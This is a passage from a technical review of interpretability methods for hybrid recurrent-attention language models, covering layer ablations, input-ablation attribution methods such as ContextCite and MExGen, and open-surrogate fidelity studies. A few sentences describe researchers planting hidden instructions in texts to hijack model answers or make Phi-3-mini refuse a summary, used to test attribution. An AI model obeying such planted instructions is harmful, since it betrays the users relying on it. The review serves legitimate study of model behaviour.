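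Their main experiment copied the vector at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, Alice is in the office, and that fact is on line 14. In the second, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen (on line 14) and Carol is in the hall. The place that the copied vector makes more likely shows what it contained:

- "office" if it contained the finished answer
- "garden" if it contained the name Alice
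- "kitchen" if it contained a pointer to line 14
- "hall" in none of these cases, which makes it a baseline

In Nemotron-H and Granite 4.0-H Micro, the vector favoured "garden" most strongly just before the last softmax layer and favoured "office" after it. Recurrent layers carried the name forward, and attention converted it into a place. On a version of the task with arbitrary codes and numbers, the four softmax layers of Nemotron-H accounted for 95% of the conversion into an answer.

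This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' division of labour, but Kale and colleagues also tested the recurrent layers after the last softmax layer. They replaced these layers' memory with the memory from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, and kept the question and the softmax layers' output the same. In Nemotron-H, replacing the memory multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7. Four of the seven hybrids tested showed an effect, with factors from 1.3 to 2.7. In the two models where they checked, the effect followed the name rather than the line number.

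The swap usually did not change the models' top answer, because attention had already put "garden" far ahead. When Kale and colleagues also skipped the last softmax layer's update at the final token, the swap changed the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories for Nemotron-H, but only 1.4 points more for the model with the smallest effect.

The two results may be compatible. Afendulev and colleagues asked whether the recurrent state alone could produce the right answer, while Kale and colleagues measured shifts in probability, which can be real but too small to change the answer. The two groups also tested different models. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no such lookup, which fits Michalak and Abreu's result. Architecture and training data do not fully determine which hybrids perform the lookup, since Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does but the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from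 does not.

### Removing every layer of one type

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested general performance instead of retrieval. They removed either all the recurrent components or all the softmax attention from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In both cases, MMLU accuracy fell to or below about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

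Perplexity rose more without the recurrent components than without softmax attention. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text and equals *e* raised to the average negative log-probability of each token, so lower is better. In Qwen, it rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the recurrent layers, a factor of about 35,200, and to 625 without the softmax layers, a factor of 82. In Falcon-H1, the factors were 53 and 3.2, respectively.

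Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 recurrent layers and 6 softmax layers, so some of the gap reflects how much of the model was removed. Removing a layer from Qwen also removed its feed-forward network, so Borobia and colleagues removed random sets of layers for comparison. Removing six random layers raised perplexity to 41,154 on average, far more than removing the six softmax layers did. But one of the five random sets included layer 0 and reached 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Without that set, the softmax layers look more important than a random selection.

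Layer 0 is also the recurrent layer whose removal destroyed retrieval in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. Both studies suggest that a layer's position can matter as much as its type.

### Larger models and more realistic questions

Zeng and colleagues repeated their removal and copying experiments on six Qwen3.5 models. The figures below appear to be averages over the three wordings of the task, which is why removal leaves 0.92 for the 9B model instead of 1.00.

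| Model | Accuracy after removing the blocks that set the query | Answers redirected by copying their output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the four smaller models, a single block guides several softmax layers. In the two largest, the experimenters had to copy the outputs of several blocks together to redirect the answer, so attention in one layer shows even less of the lookup. The 35B model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, depends on these blocks much more than the 27B model does, so the backup does not simply grow with model size.

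The retrieval studies mostly used short, artificial texts: eight-entry dictionaries, lists of 17 facts, or one sentence hidden among essays. Researchers can change one fact in such a text and know what the answer should be. Answering a question about a contract also takes reasoning and knowledge from training, and the computation may be split differently between recurrent and softmax layers for such questions.

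The tested models are also small compared with the largest hybrids. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduced the series with a model of 397 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest model Zeng and colleagues tested. The larger model's weights are public, so researchers with enough computing power could run the same experiments on it.

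## Changing the input and measuring the output

A user of a closed model can delete a sentence from the prompt, send the prompt again and see whether the answer changes. This works on transformers, recurrent models and hybrids because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Researchers use such ablations to check attention-based scores, but an ablation can also serve as an explanation by itself.

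### The procedure

Suppose a user gives a model a 50-sentence lease and asks, "May the tenant keep a dog? Answer Yes or No." The model answers "No", and the user wants to know which sentences led to that answer.

1. Split the lease into parts. Sentences are a common choice, but the parts can also be words, paragraphs or whole documents. The question and the instructions stay in place.
2. Send the complete prompt and record a score for the answer.
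3. Remove one or more parts, send the shortened prompt and record the score again.
4. Repeat with other parts missing, then give each part a score that reflects how much its absence changed the answer.

Methods differ in which parts of the input they remove together and how they turn the results into one score per part. All of them need a number that measures the model's answer.

### Log-odds as the score

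Questions with one-word answers work well when the API returns log-probabilities, because the log-probabilities of the answers can be compared directly. Suppose that, given the complete lease, the model assigns "No" a log-probability of −0.05 and "Yes" −3.05. The log-odds of "No" against "Yes" are the difference, 3.0. Without sentence 12, which bans animals, the log-probabilities are −1.25 and −0.35, so the log-odds are −0.9. The score for sentence 12 is the drop in log-odds when it is removed, 3.0 − (−0.9) = 3.9.

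Log-odds are a better score than the log-probability of "No" alone because of how a model computes probabilities. Let *z* be the last hidden vector and uₜ the row of the final projection for token *t*, so that the token's logit is z · uₜ. The softmax gives

log P(t) = z · uₜ − log Σᵥ exp(z · uᵥ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it changes whenever any token's logit changes. For a second token *s*, the same sum appears in log P(s), and subtraction cancels it:

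log P(t) − log P(s) = z · (uₜ − uₛ)

For example, suppose "No", "Yes" and "Maybe" have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and deleting a sentence raises the logit of "Maybe" to 3 without changing the others. The log-odds of "No" against "Yes" are still 1, because the sentence had no effect on the choice between those two answers. But the log-probability of "No" falls from −0.41 to −1.41, which could be misread as evidence that the sentence supported "No".

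The identity holds for any model that ends with a linear projection and a softmax, as Mamba and the hybrids do. But it requires the log-probabilities of both tokens. If "Yes" drops out of the 20 tokens an API lists, the user learns only that "Yes" is less likely than all of them.

### When the model returns only text

Many closed models return no log-probabilities, so the user has to send each version of the prompt many times and count the answers. The counts vary by chance. If the model says "No" with probability 0.80 to the complete lease and 0.75 to a shortened one, and the user collects *n* answers to each, the standard error of the difference is

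√(0.80 × 0.20 / n + 0.75 × 0.25 / n) = √(0.3475 / n)

For the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, *n* must be about 560. Large effects take far fewer answers:

| Probability with the complete prompt | Probability with the shortened prompt | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | about 150 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | about 560 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | about 13,000 |

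Even with 560 answers per version, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,100 answers per version. In a test of 50 sentences, two or three that have no effect will pass the two-standard-error threshold by chance.

Removing the lease's sentences one at a time, with 560 answers per version, would take about 28,600 answers. Omitting a random half of the sentences from every request takes fewer. Out of 1,600 answers, about 800 come from prompts that contain sentence 12 and 800 from prompts that lack it. A difference in probability of 0.05 between those groups equals two standard errors even in the worst case, when the probability is near one half. The same 1,600 answers can be used to measure the effects of the other 49 sentences. But they measure a sentence's average effect when half the lease is missing,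 which may differ from its effect in the complete lease.

### From ablations to scores

Leave-one-out takes 51 different prompts for a 50-sentence lease: the complete one, and one for each missing sentence.

Shapley values take combinations into account. Imagine starting with an empty lease and adding the sentences one by one in a random order, noting how much the score changes as each one arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Written as a sum over every set *S* of the other sentences, with *n* sentences in total and f(S) as the score for a prompt containing only *S*, it is

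φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The values of all the sentences add up to the difference in score between the complete prompt and the empty one. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset, and 50 sentences have 2⁵⁰ subsets, more than a quadrillion. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample. Adding the sentences one at a time in 100 random orders takes about 4,900 prompts.

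A third approach is to fit a linear formula to the results of random ablations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete each sentence with a probability of one half and record the probability *p* that the model would still give its original answer. (Cohen-Wang later developed AT2.) They convert *p* to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fit

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅₀v₅₀

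where vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was missing. The coefficients *w* are the scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets 32 ablations suffice even for a text of 98 sentences.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that offers a choice of methods. C-LIME, its version of LIME, makes ten queries per part of the prompt and removes at most three parts at a time. It therefore describes how the model behaves on prompts close to the original, while ContextCite's formula has to cover prompts with half the text missing. L-SHAP, MExGen's version of Shapley values, considers only combinations of a sentence with its near neighbours.

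| Method | Different prompts for 50 sentences |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 33 (32 ablations and the original) |
| Leave-one-out | 51 |
| L-SHAP | about 430 |
| C-LIME | about 500 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 4,900 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 1,100,000,000,000,000 |

The L-SHAP figure is for the settings that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used, with two neighbours on each side, and for software that never sends the same prompt twice. All the counts are for one query per prompt, which is enough when the API returns probabilities.

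### Two sentences with the same fact

Leases often state the same rule more than once. Suppose sentences 12 and 40 both ban animals, and the model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 if the lease contains at least one of them and 0.10 if it contains neither.

Deleting either sentence 12 or sentence 40 leaves the probability at 0.95, because the other sentence is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives each sentence a score of 0, even though the answer depends entirely on the pair.

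The Shapley calculation averages each sentence's effect over the two possible orders. If sentence 12 comes first, it raises the probability by 0.85 and sentence 40 adds nothing. If sentence 40 comes first, the reverse is true. Each sentence's Shapley value is therefore (0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.425, and the two values add up to the full 0.85.

However, two sentences can each have a Shapley value of 0.425 without being duplicates. Suppose instead that the model needs both sentences, because one bans "animals listed in Schedule B" and the other contains the schedule. The probability is then 0.95 with both and 0.10 otherwise. Whichever sentence is added first adds nothing and the second adds 0.85, so each again averages 0.425.

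| Score for each sentence | Either sentence is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Linear fit to the probabilities | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values together distinguish the two cases. It often takes fewer model calls to delete every sentence on the topic at once and see whether the answer changes.

A linear formula also fits duplicates badly. Fitted to the probabilities of the four possible prompts, it predicts an impossible probability of 1.16 when both sentences are present. Fitting log(p / (1 − p)) instead keeps the predictions between 0 and 1, but the formula still predicts 0.29 with neither sentence, where the true value is 0.10, and 0.84 with one of them, where the true value is 0.95.

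Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to fail in this way when many sentences contain the same information. The failure gets worse as the number of copies grows. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random ablation removes all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average, so a set of 32 ablations will probably never show that the fact matters. They suggest checking whether the formula predicts the results of ablations that weren't used to fit it.

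Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution raise a more general form of this worry. They advise caution with LIME and Shapley values because research from 2024 found that transformers cannot represent additive models, in which each part of the input contributes separately. A linear fit can still be a good approximation for a particular text and answer, and the held-out ablations show whether it is.

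### Tests of the methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of several question-answering and summarisation datasets. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and a measure of textual similarity. It also beat Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, especially when both used few ablations. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

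How much computation this saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the text. Articles in the TyDi QA dataset averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. Scoring single words worked less well than scoring sentences, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and words depend more on each other than sentences do.

They also hid instructions in texts to hijack the model's answer, and checked whether ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 algorithm-written ones. Both Phi-3-mini sets are too small to give precise rates.

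All of these tests require the probability of a fixed answer after each deletion. A chat API cannot supply this if it returns probabilities only for newly generated text. ContextCite does not need access to a model's internals, but it does need these probabilities.

*AttriBoT* (2024) also starts from the probability of a fixed answer, and it speeds up leave-one-out with shortcuts that can be combined. The hierarchical shortcut scores whole groups of sentences first, then scores single sentences only within the most important groups. If the lease has ten paragraphs of five sentences and the user keeps the best two, this takes 21 prompts instead of 51. Another shortcut uses a smaller model to do part of the scoring. Keeping fewer groups or using a smaller model is faster but less accurate. In the paper's experiments, no existing method was both faster and more accurate than the shortcuts. Like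 leave-one-out, the hierarchical shortcut can miss repeated information. If two paragraphs both ban animals, neither may score highly enough to have its sentences scored.

MExGen can run on a model's text output alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the probability of the original answer with the similarity between the original answer and the new one. They tried several similarity measures, including the distance between the two answers' embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of one answer with those of the other.

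They tested the framework on two small models that supplied probabilities, DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, and on Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model accessed through an API. They deleted the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed, with a larger change being better. They compared the framework with PartitionSHAP, a method from a widely used software package.

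| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| News summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries (CNN), DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries (CNN), Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

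C-LIME did best or tied for best in four of the five rows, but its lead over PartitionSHAP was small on Flan-UL2, the only model Monteiro Paes and colleagues treated as text-only. In those rows, the same measure was used to produce the scores and to evaluate them, so the table doesn't show how well text-only scores predict changes in the model's probabilities. For DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, they could compare rankings based on log-probabilities with rankings based on text, and the two differed clearly. They recommend log-probabilities whenever the API supplies them.

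Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, who more often chose the BERTScore versions as the better account of how the model wrote its summary. The researchers take this as a sign that text-only access may sometimes be no disadvantage. But the participants couldn't see what the model had done, so their choices show how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful.

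*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values without sending shortened prompts. It stores a vector for the text leading up to each token in the context, then finds the stored vectors closest to the one for the text leading up to a given token in the answer. If the context continues with the same token there, that context token gets credit. The Shapley values describe this nearest-neighbour lookup, which stands in for the language model.

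They evaluated it with three open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets in which people had marked the passage behind each key word of an answer, TokenShapley found the right passage 91% to 93% and 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 76% to 84% and 62% to 71% for a method based on hidden states. Its results against ContextCite depend on the test:

| Test | TokenShapley | ContextCite, few ablations | ContextCite, more ablations |
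|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list (accuracy, Llama) | 100% | 82.8% (8) | 100% (64) |
| Match the passage that people marked (F1) | 0.417 | 0.329 (8) | 0.412 (256) |
| Fall in log-probability after deletion (Llama) | 1.01 | 0.88 (8) | 1.38 (64) |

TokenShapley did slightly better at finding text that people considered the source of the answer. With 64 ablations, ContextCite did better at finding text whose removal affects the model, which is what attribution means here. The TokenShapley paper describes its stored vectors as hidden states in one place and as the output of an embedding model in another. Hidden states are unavailable for a closed model. With a separate embedding model, the method could run on text alone, but any two models that gave the same answer to the same prompt would then get the same scores, even if they had relied on different parts of the prompt.

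Another method does query the model and needs only text in return. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace one word at a time with near-synonyms supplied by GPT-4. They collect 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each modified one, convert all the answers to embeddings and compute the energy distance:

2 × (average distance between the two sets) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

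If two answers to the original prompt are 0.10 apart on average, two answers to the modified prompt are 0.12 apart, and an answer to one prompt is 0.25 from an answer to the other, the energy distance is 2 × 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.28. If the modification doesn't affect the answers, the energy distance is close to 0. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the answers between the two sets hundreds of times and recompute the distance each time.

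Rauba and colleagues ran the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, using short legal and medical texts, but had no ground truth to check the scores against. In the medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they interpreted as a sign that the model was stable. Forty answers per version are enough to distinguish probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 for a yes-or-no outcome, but not 0.80 and 0.75, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. Swapping in synonyms also measures sensitivity to wording, so changing "animals" to "pets" in the lease might leave every answer the same even though that sentence decides the case.

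*SMA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines random changes to the input with a linear fit to find out whether an answer came from a model's training data or from documents that a search tool supplied. The method needs no weights, gradients or attention, but the auditor must be able to switch the search tool on and off, which not every commercial product allows.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs on text alone? |
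|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer after each deletion | No |
| AttriBoT | Probability of the original answer after each deletion | No |
| MExGen | Log-probabilities, or just new answers and a separate similarity model | Yes |
| TokenShapley | The answer, plus hidden states or a separate embedding model | Only with a separate embedding model, and then it doesn't test the model |
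| Synonym replacement (Rauba and colleagues) | 40 answers per version of the prompt | Yes |

For yes-or-no questions, anyone with a text-only API can also do this without a similarity model, by leaving out one part of the prompt at a time or keeping random halves of it and counting the answers, as in the lease example.

### Prompts with missing sentences

Deleting text can produce a prompt unlike anything the model normally receives, and how the model behaves on such a prompt may be weak evidence of how it behaves on the original. Deletion can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

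One remedy is to replace the text instead of deleting it. Bau Lab describes ReAGent, a method that swaps each token for plausible alternatives from another language model. But when Monteiro Paes and colleagues masked words and had BERT fill the gaps with words that fit the sentence, they found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

Choosing larger parts to remove is often more useful, because a whole paragraph or retrieved document can usually be removed without making the surrounding text ungrammatical or leaving a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Removing only a few parts at once, as C-LIME does, also keeps the prompt closer to the original. The objection is weakest when the shortened prompt is realistic. A lease without a clause on animals is an ordinary lease, so the model's answer to it shows how the model behaves on realistic input, even if the user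 made the prompt by deleting that clause.

### Answers without a single score

A log-odds score suits a "Yes" or "No" answer but not a three-paragraph summary. With an open-weight model, the natural score for longer text is the log-probability of the whole original output, or of one statement in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score each sentence of an answer separately, using the same 32 ablations for all of them.

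When an answer is split into statements, a statement that follows from an earlier one can appear to have no source in the context. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, deleting his birth year from the context barely changes the probability of "34" as long as the first statement stays in the answer, because his age follows from that statement.

When a model returns only text, a similarity score can replace the probability, but it may miss the detail that matters. Most similarity measures would rate "The tenant must pay within 30 days" and "The tenant must pay within 60 days" as nearly the same sentence. Asking questions with fixed answers about the output is more reliable. To explain why a summary mentions a late fee, a user can generate summaries from each version of the lease and compare the proportions that mention one. The sample sizes for "Yes" and "No"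 then apply unchanged. The same sentence in the lease can score differently on different questions, which is reasonable because the sentence that explains a late fee need not explain the tone of the summary.

A reasoning model generates new hidden reasoning for every request, so the score also includes the effect of a deletion on that reasoning. The answer may change because the model no longer has the deleted sentence, or because its reasoning was different.

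### Long prompts

Leave-one-out quickly becomes expensive as texts get longer. Doubling the length quadruples the number of tokens sent, because there are twice as many sentences to delete and each query is twice as long. For a contract with 4,000 sentences and 100,000 tokens, the method would send about 400 million tokens. If the provider caches prompts, each query can reuse the text before the deleted sentence, which saves about half of the processing on average.

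Running ContextCite's 32 ablations on the same contract would send about 1.6 million tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of ablations needs to grow only in proportion to the number of sentences that matter times the logarithm of the total number of sentences. By that rule, a 4,000-sentence document would need roughly twice as many ablations as a 50-sentence one if the answer still depended on the same few sentences. An answer that draws on dozens of clauses would need many more.

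Scoring large parts before small ones also limits the number of queries. MExGen scores sentences first and then splits no more than three of them into phrases. For the 50-sentence lease, if each of those three has five phrases, the second round has 47 sentences and 15 phrases to score. C-LIME would use 620 queries for that round and 1,120 for both rounds. For the 4,000-sentence contract, leave-one-out takes 180 deletions to score 80 sections of 50 sentences and then every sentence in the two highest-scoring sections.

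These reductions apply to the number of different prompts. On a text-only API, each prompt may still require dozens or hundreds of sampled answers, so measuring small effects in long documents remains impractical for most users.

### Influence without a mechanism

According to Bau Lab, input attribution identifies what a model used but not how. In the dictionary task on Qwen3.5-9B, deleting "mango=wood" would show that the answer depends on that entry, but not that a recurrent block chose the entry and a softmax layer retrieved the value. Two models with different architectures could produce the same attribution scores.

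Many users care mainly about how the input affects the output. A lender who needs to know whether an applicant's name changes a decision can find out by changing the name, without looking inside the model. Ablating parts of the input can also reveal unexpected causes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted an attack in an article about a town in New York to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but when they used ContextCite to find out why, the highest score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even when the attack was removed.

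A score near zero is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the sentence, found the same fact elsewhere in the prompt, or learned it in training. Editing the fact can help tell these apart. If a text says a company's headquarters are in Paris, a user can change every mention to Lyon and ask again. A model that answers "Lyon" is using the text, while one that still answers "Paris" is probably relying on what it learned in training. Deleting the sentence would not distinguish these cases, because the answer would be the same in both.

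## Studying an open model in place of a closed one

Ablating the input can show that a closed model's answer depends on a sentence, but not how the model used that sentence. To find out how, researchers often study a surrogate model, usually an open-weight one whose attention matrices they can read, and assume that the closed model, called the target, works in the same way.

A researcher could give the same prompt, with its 50-sentence lease, to an open model and find an attention head that puts most of its weight on sentence 12. Concluding from this that the closed model also took its answer from sentence 12 assumes that the attention weights reflect what caused the open model's answer, which ablations often contradict. It also assumes that the closed model reached its answer the same way, which studying the open model cannot confirm. If the closed model is a hybrid, its recurrent layers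 may do what an attention head does in the open model.

### How alike language models are inside

Much interpretability research looks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the model is switched off. If circuits were the same in every model, a circuit found in an open model would also explain how a closed model does the same task.

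There is some evidence that findings from one model can carry over to another. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites studies in which similar algorithms recur across model sizes, and even in both transformers and Mamba, although the components that carry them out differ. The paper's method learns a mapping that predicts one model's circuits from another's, but tuning the mapping involves testing how faithful the predicted circuits are, which requires access to the internals of both models. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or task.

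Even within one model, a circuit does not always transfer between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of such variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

Evidence from hidden states is also mixed. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the hidden states of 16 open models on 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotation and overall scale. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could use the hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, so findings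 about early layers seem more likely to transfer between models than findings about late ones.

But in a control comparison, models with random parameters had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). A high score can therefore come from shared architecture, even if the models haven't learned the same thing.

### Four measures of a surrogate

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested the inference directly. Working at Meta, they compared open models with models they could reach only through an API, using the log-odds between two possible answers. They defined four kinds of agreement:

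| Measure | What it compares | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | The two models' log-odds on the same prompts | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution fidelity | The changes in log-odds when the same sentence or word is missing | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic fidelity | Internal values, such as the attention each sentence receives | Weights of both |
| Cross-level fidelity | The surrogate's internal values and the target's changes in log-odds | Weights of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the target |

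For yes-or-no questions, each measure is an r², the square of the correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if a straight line converts one list exactly into the other, and 0 if a straight line does not help predict one from the other. The scale of either list does not affect r², which matters because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama 3.1-8B stay below 10.

Two models can have the same log-odds for different reasons. Suppose both models favour "No" with log-odds of 3. Deleting sentence 12 lowers the first model's log-odds by 3 and leaves the second's unchanged, while deleting sentence 31 does the reverse. An explanation of one model would then be wrong for the other.

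To study the internals, Chlenski and colleagues split each change in log-odds into parts. Deleting a sentence moves the model's last hidden vector by some amount Δz, and the log-odds change by

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

where v is the difference between the two answers' rows in the final projection. If the vector moves by a length of 5, v has a length of 2 and the cosine is 0.1, the log-odds change by 1. With a cosine of −0.1 they change by −1, although the vector moved just as far. Two models can therefore agree on how much a deletion disturbs them (magnitude) but not on which answer it favours (alignment).

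### Eleven models, with one sentence missing at a time

The eleven models came from four families: four sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), four Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues ran the Qwen models and Llama 3.1-8B themselves. They called the other three Llama models through an API and treated them as closed, although their weights are public. They had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models return no log-probabilities.

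The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the evidence. The researchers deleted, one at a time, every sentence of every prompt, including the instructions and the question, which came to 27,516 deletions per model. They also deleted single words, using a sample of 10,000. The other tests were WinoGrande, in which the model fills a blank with one of two options; RACE, a multiple-choice reading exam; and ANLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another.

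The table gives the median over pairs of models. The RACE column uses a version of the score for several answers, so its values can be compared only with each other.

| Measure | BoolQ, sentences | BoolQ, words | WinoGrande | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 | 0.791 |
| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.334 |
| Average attention (open models) | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
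| Magnitude (open models) | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.668 | 0.777 |
| Alignment (open models) | 0.201 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.094 |
| Attention in one model against attribution in another | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

On BoolQ, every pair of models agreed less on attributions than on predictions. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, versions 3.1 and 3.3, had the highest attribution fidelity, 0.826. Pairs of one open and one closed model ranged from 0.031 to 0.555, with a median of 0.404. The median for pairs from the same family was only slightly higher than for pairs from different families, 0.489 against 0.439.

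Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and estimated that if noise were the only source of disagreement, any pair would have an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913. For a lower limit, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, within prompts where the models' answers matched the same pattern. Fidelity was then 0.175, mostly because deleting the question weakens any model's answer. When they counted only the passage sentences, fidelity fell to 0.017 with shuffling but only to 0.404 without it, so part of the agreement depends on what the sentences say.

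The open models' attention was far more alike. Even Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which had low prediction and attribution fidelity, attended to much the same sentences as the larger models in its family. But a sentence's average attention in one model had almost no linear relationship with how deleting that sentence affected another model's answer (median r² = 0.002).

Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern the access-validity inversion. Reading attention requires full access to a model, and attention looks stable across models, but it hardly predicts the effects of deleting text. Someone with access only to log-probabilities can measure those effects directly.

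### How much of the inversion comes from the yardstick

The study judges every attribution against leave-one-out, which is itself an ablation, so ablation methods have a built-in advantage. Leave-one-out also misses facts that the text repeats, so a head that attends to both copies would look wrong.

The 0.002 figure is also low because attention weights are never negative, while deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the change, average attention explained 0.199 of the variance in its size. Part of this came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect. On passage sentences alone, the figure was 0.136, or 0.114 after a correction for sentence length. Attention in a surrogate therefore only weakly predicts how much a sentence matters to the target, and it predicts almost nothing about which answer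 the sentence supports.

Another internal signal, how far a deletion moved the surrogate's last vector, did better. It explained 0.425 of the size of the target's change on passage sentences. It explained only 0.108 across the whole prompt, because deleting an instruction moves the vector a lot but rarely changes the answer. The inversion therefore applies more to attention than to internal values in general.

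The study combined attention across heads in three simple ways: the average, the maximum and rollout. The choice matters, since rollout was almost uncorrelated with the other two (an r² of at most 0.054). The study did not test learned combinations such as AT2, whose coefficients predicted the effects of ablations well within a single model. No one has tested whether AT2's scores in an open model would predict the effects of ablations in a closed one.

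### Agreement on the answer

Prediction fidelity is higher than attribution fidelity, which suggests that the models give the same answers for different reasons. Chlenski and colleagues found that much of this gap comes from pooling questions with different answers.

Suppose the right answer to three questions is "True", and one model gives "True" log-odds of 3, 4 and 5 while another gives it 5, 2 and 5. The r² between the two lists is 0. If we add three "False" questions with the same log-odds negated, r² over all six questions rises to 0.85, because both models put the "True" questions above zero and the "False" ones below. A deletion score is the difference between two log-odds on the same question, so it does not contain this shared offset.

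| BoolQ questions | Prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is True | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Answer is False | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is True, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is False, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models answered correctly and every question had the same right answer, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity in nearly every pair. The last two rows show that a pooled prediction score mostly measures whether two models get the same questions right. They don't show that the models agree more on reasons than on answers, because these subsets have a narrower range of log-odds, which tends to lower any correlation between them. The pooled score is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity ranked the 55 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.94).

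### Where Qwen 2.5-14B matched GPT-4o

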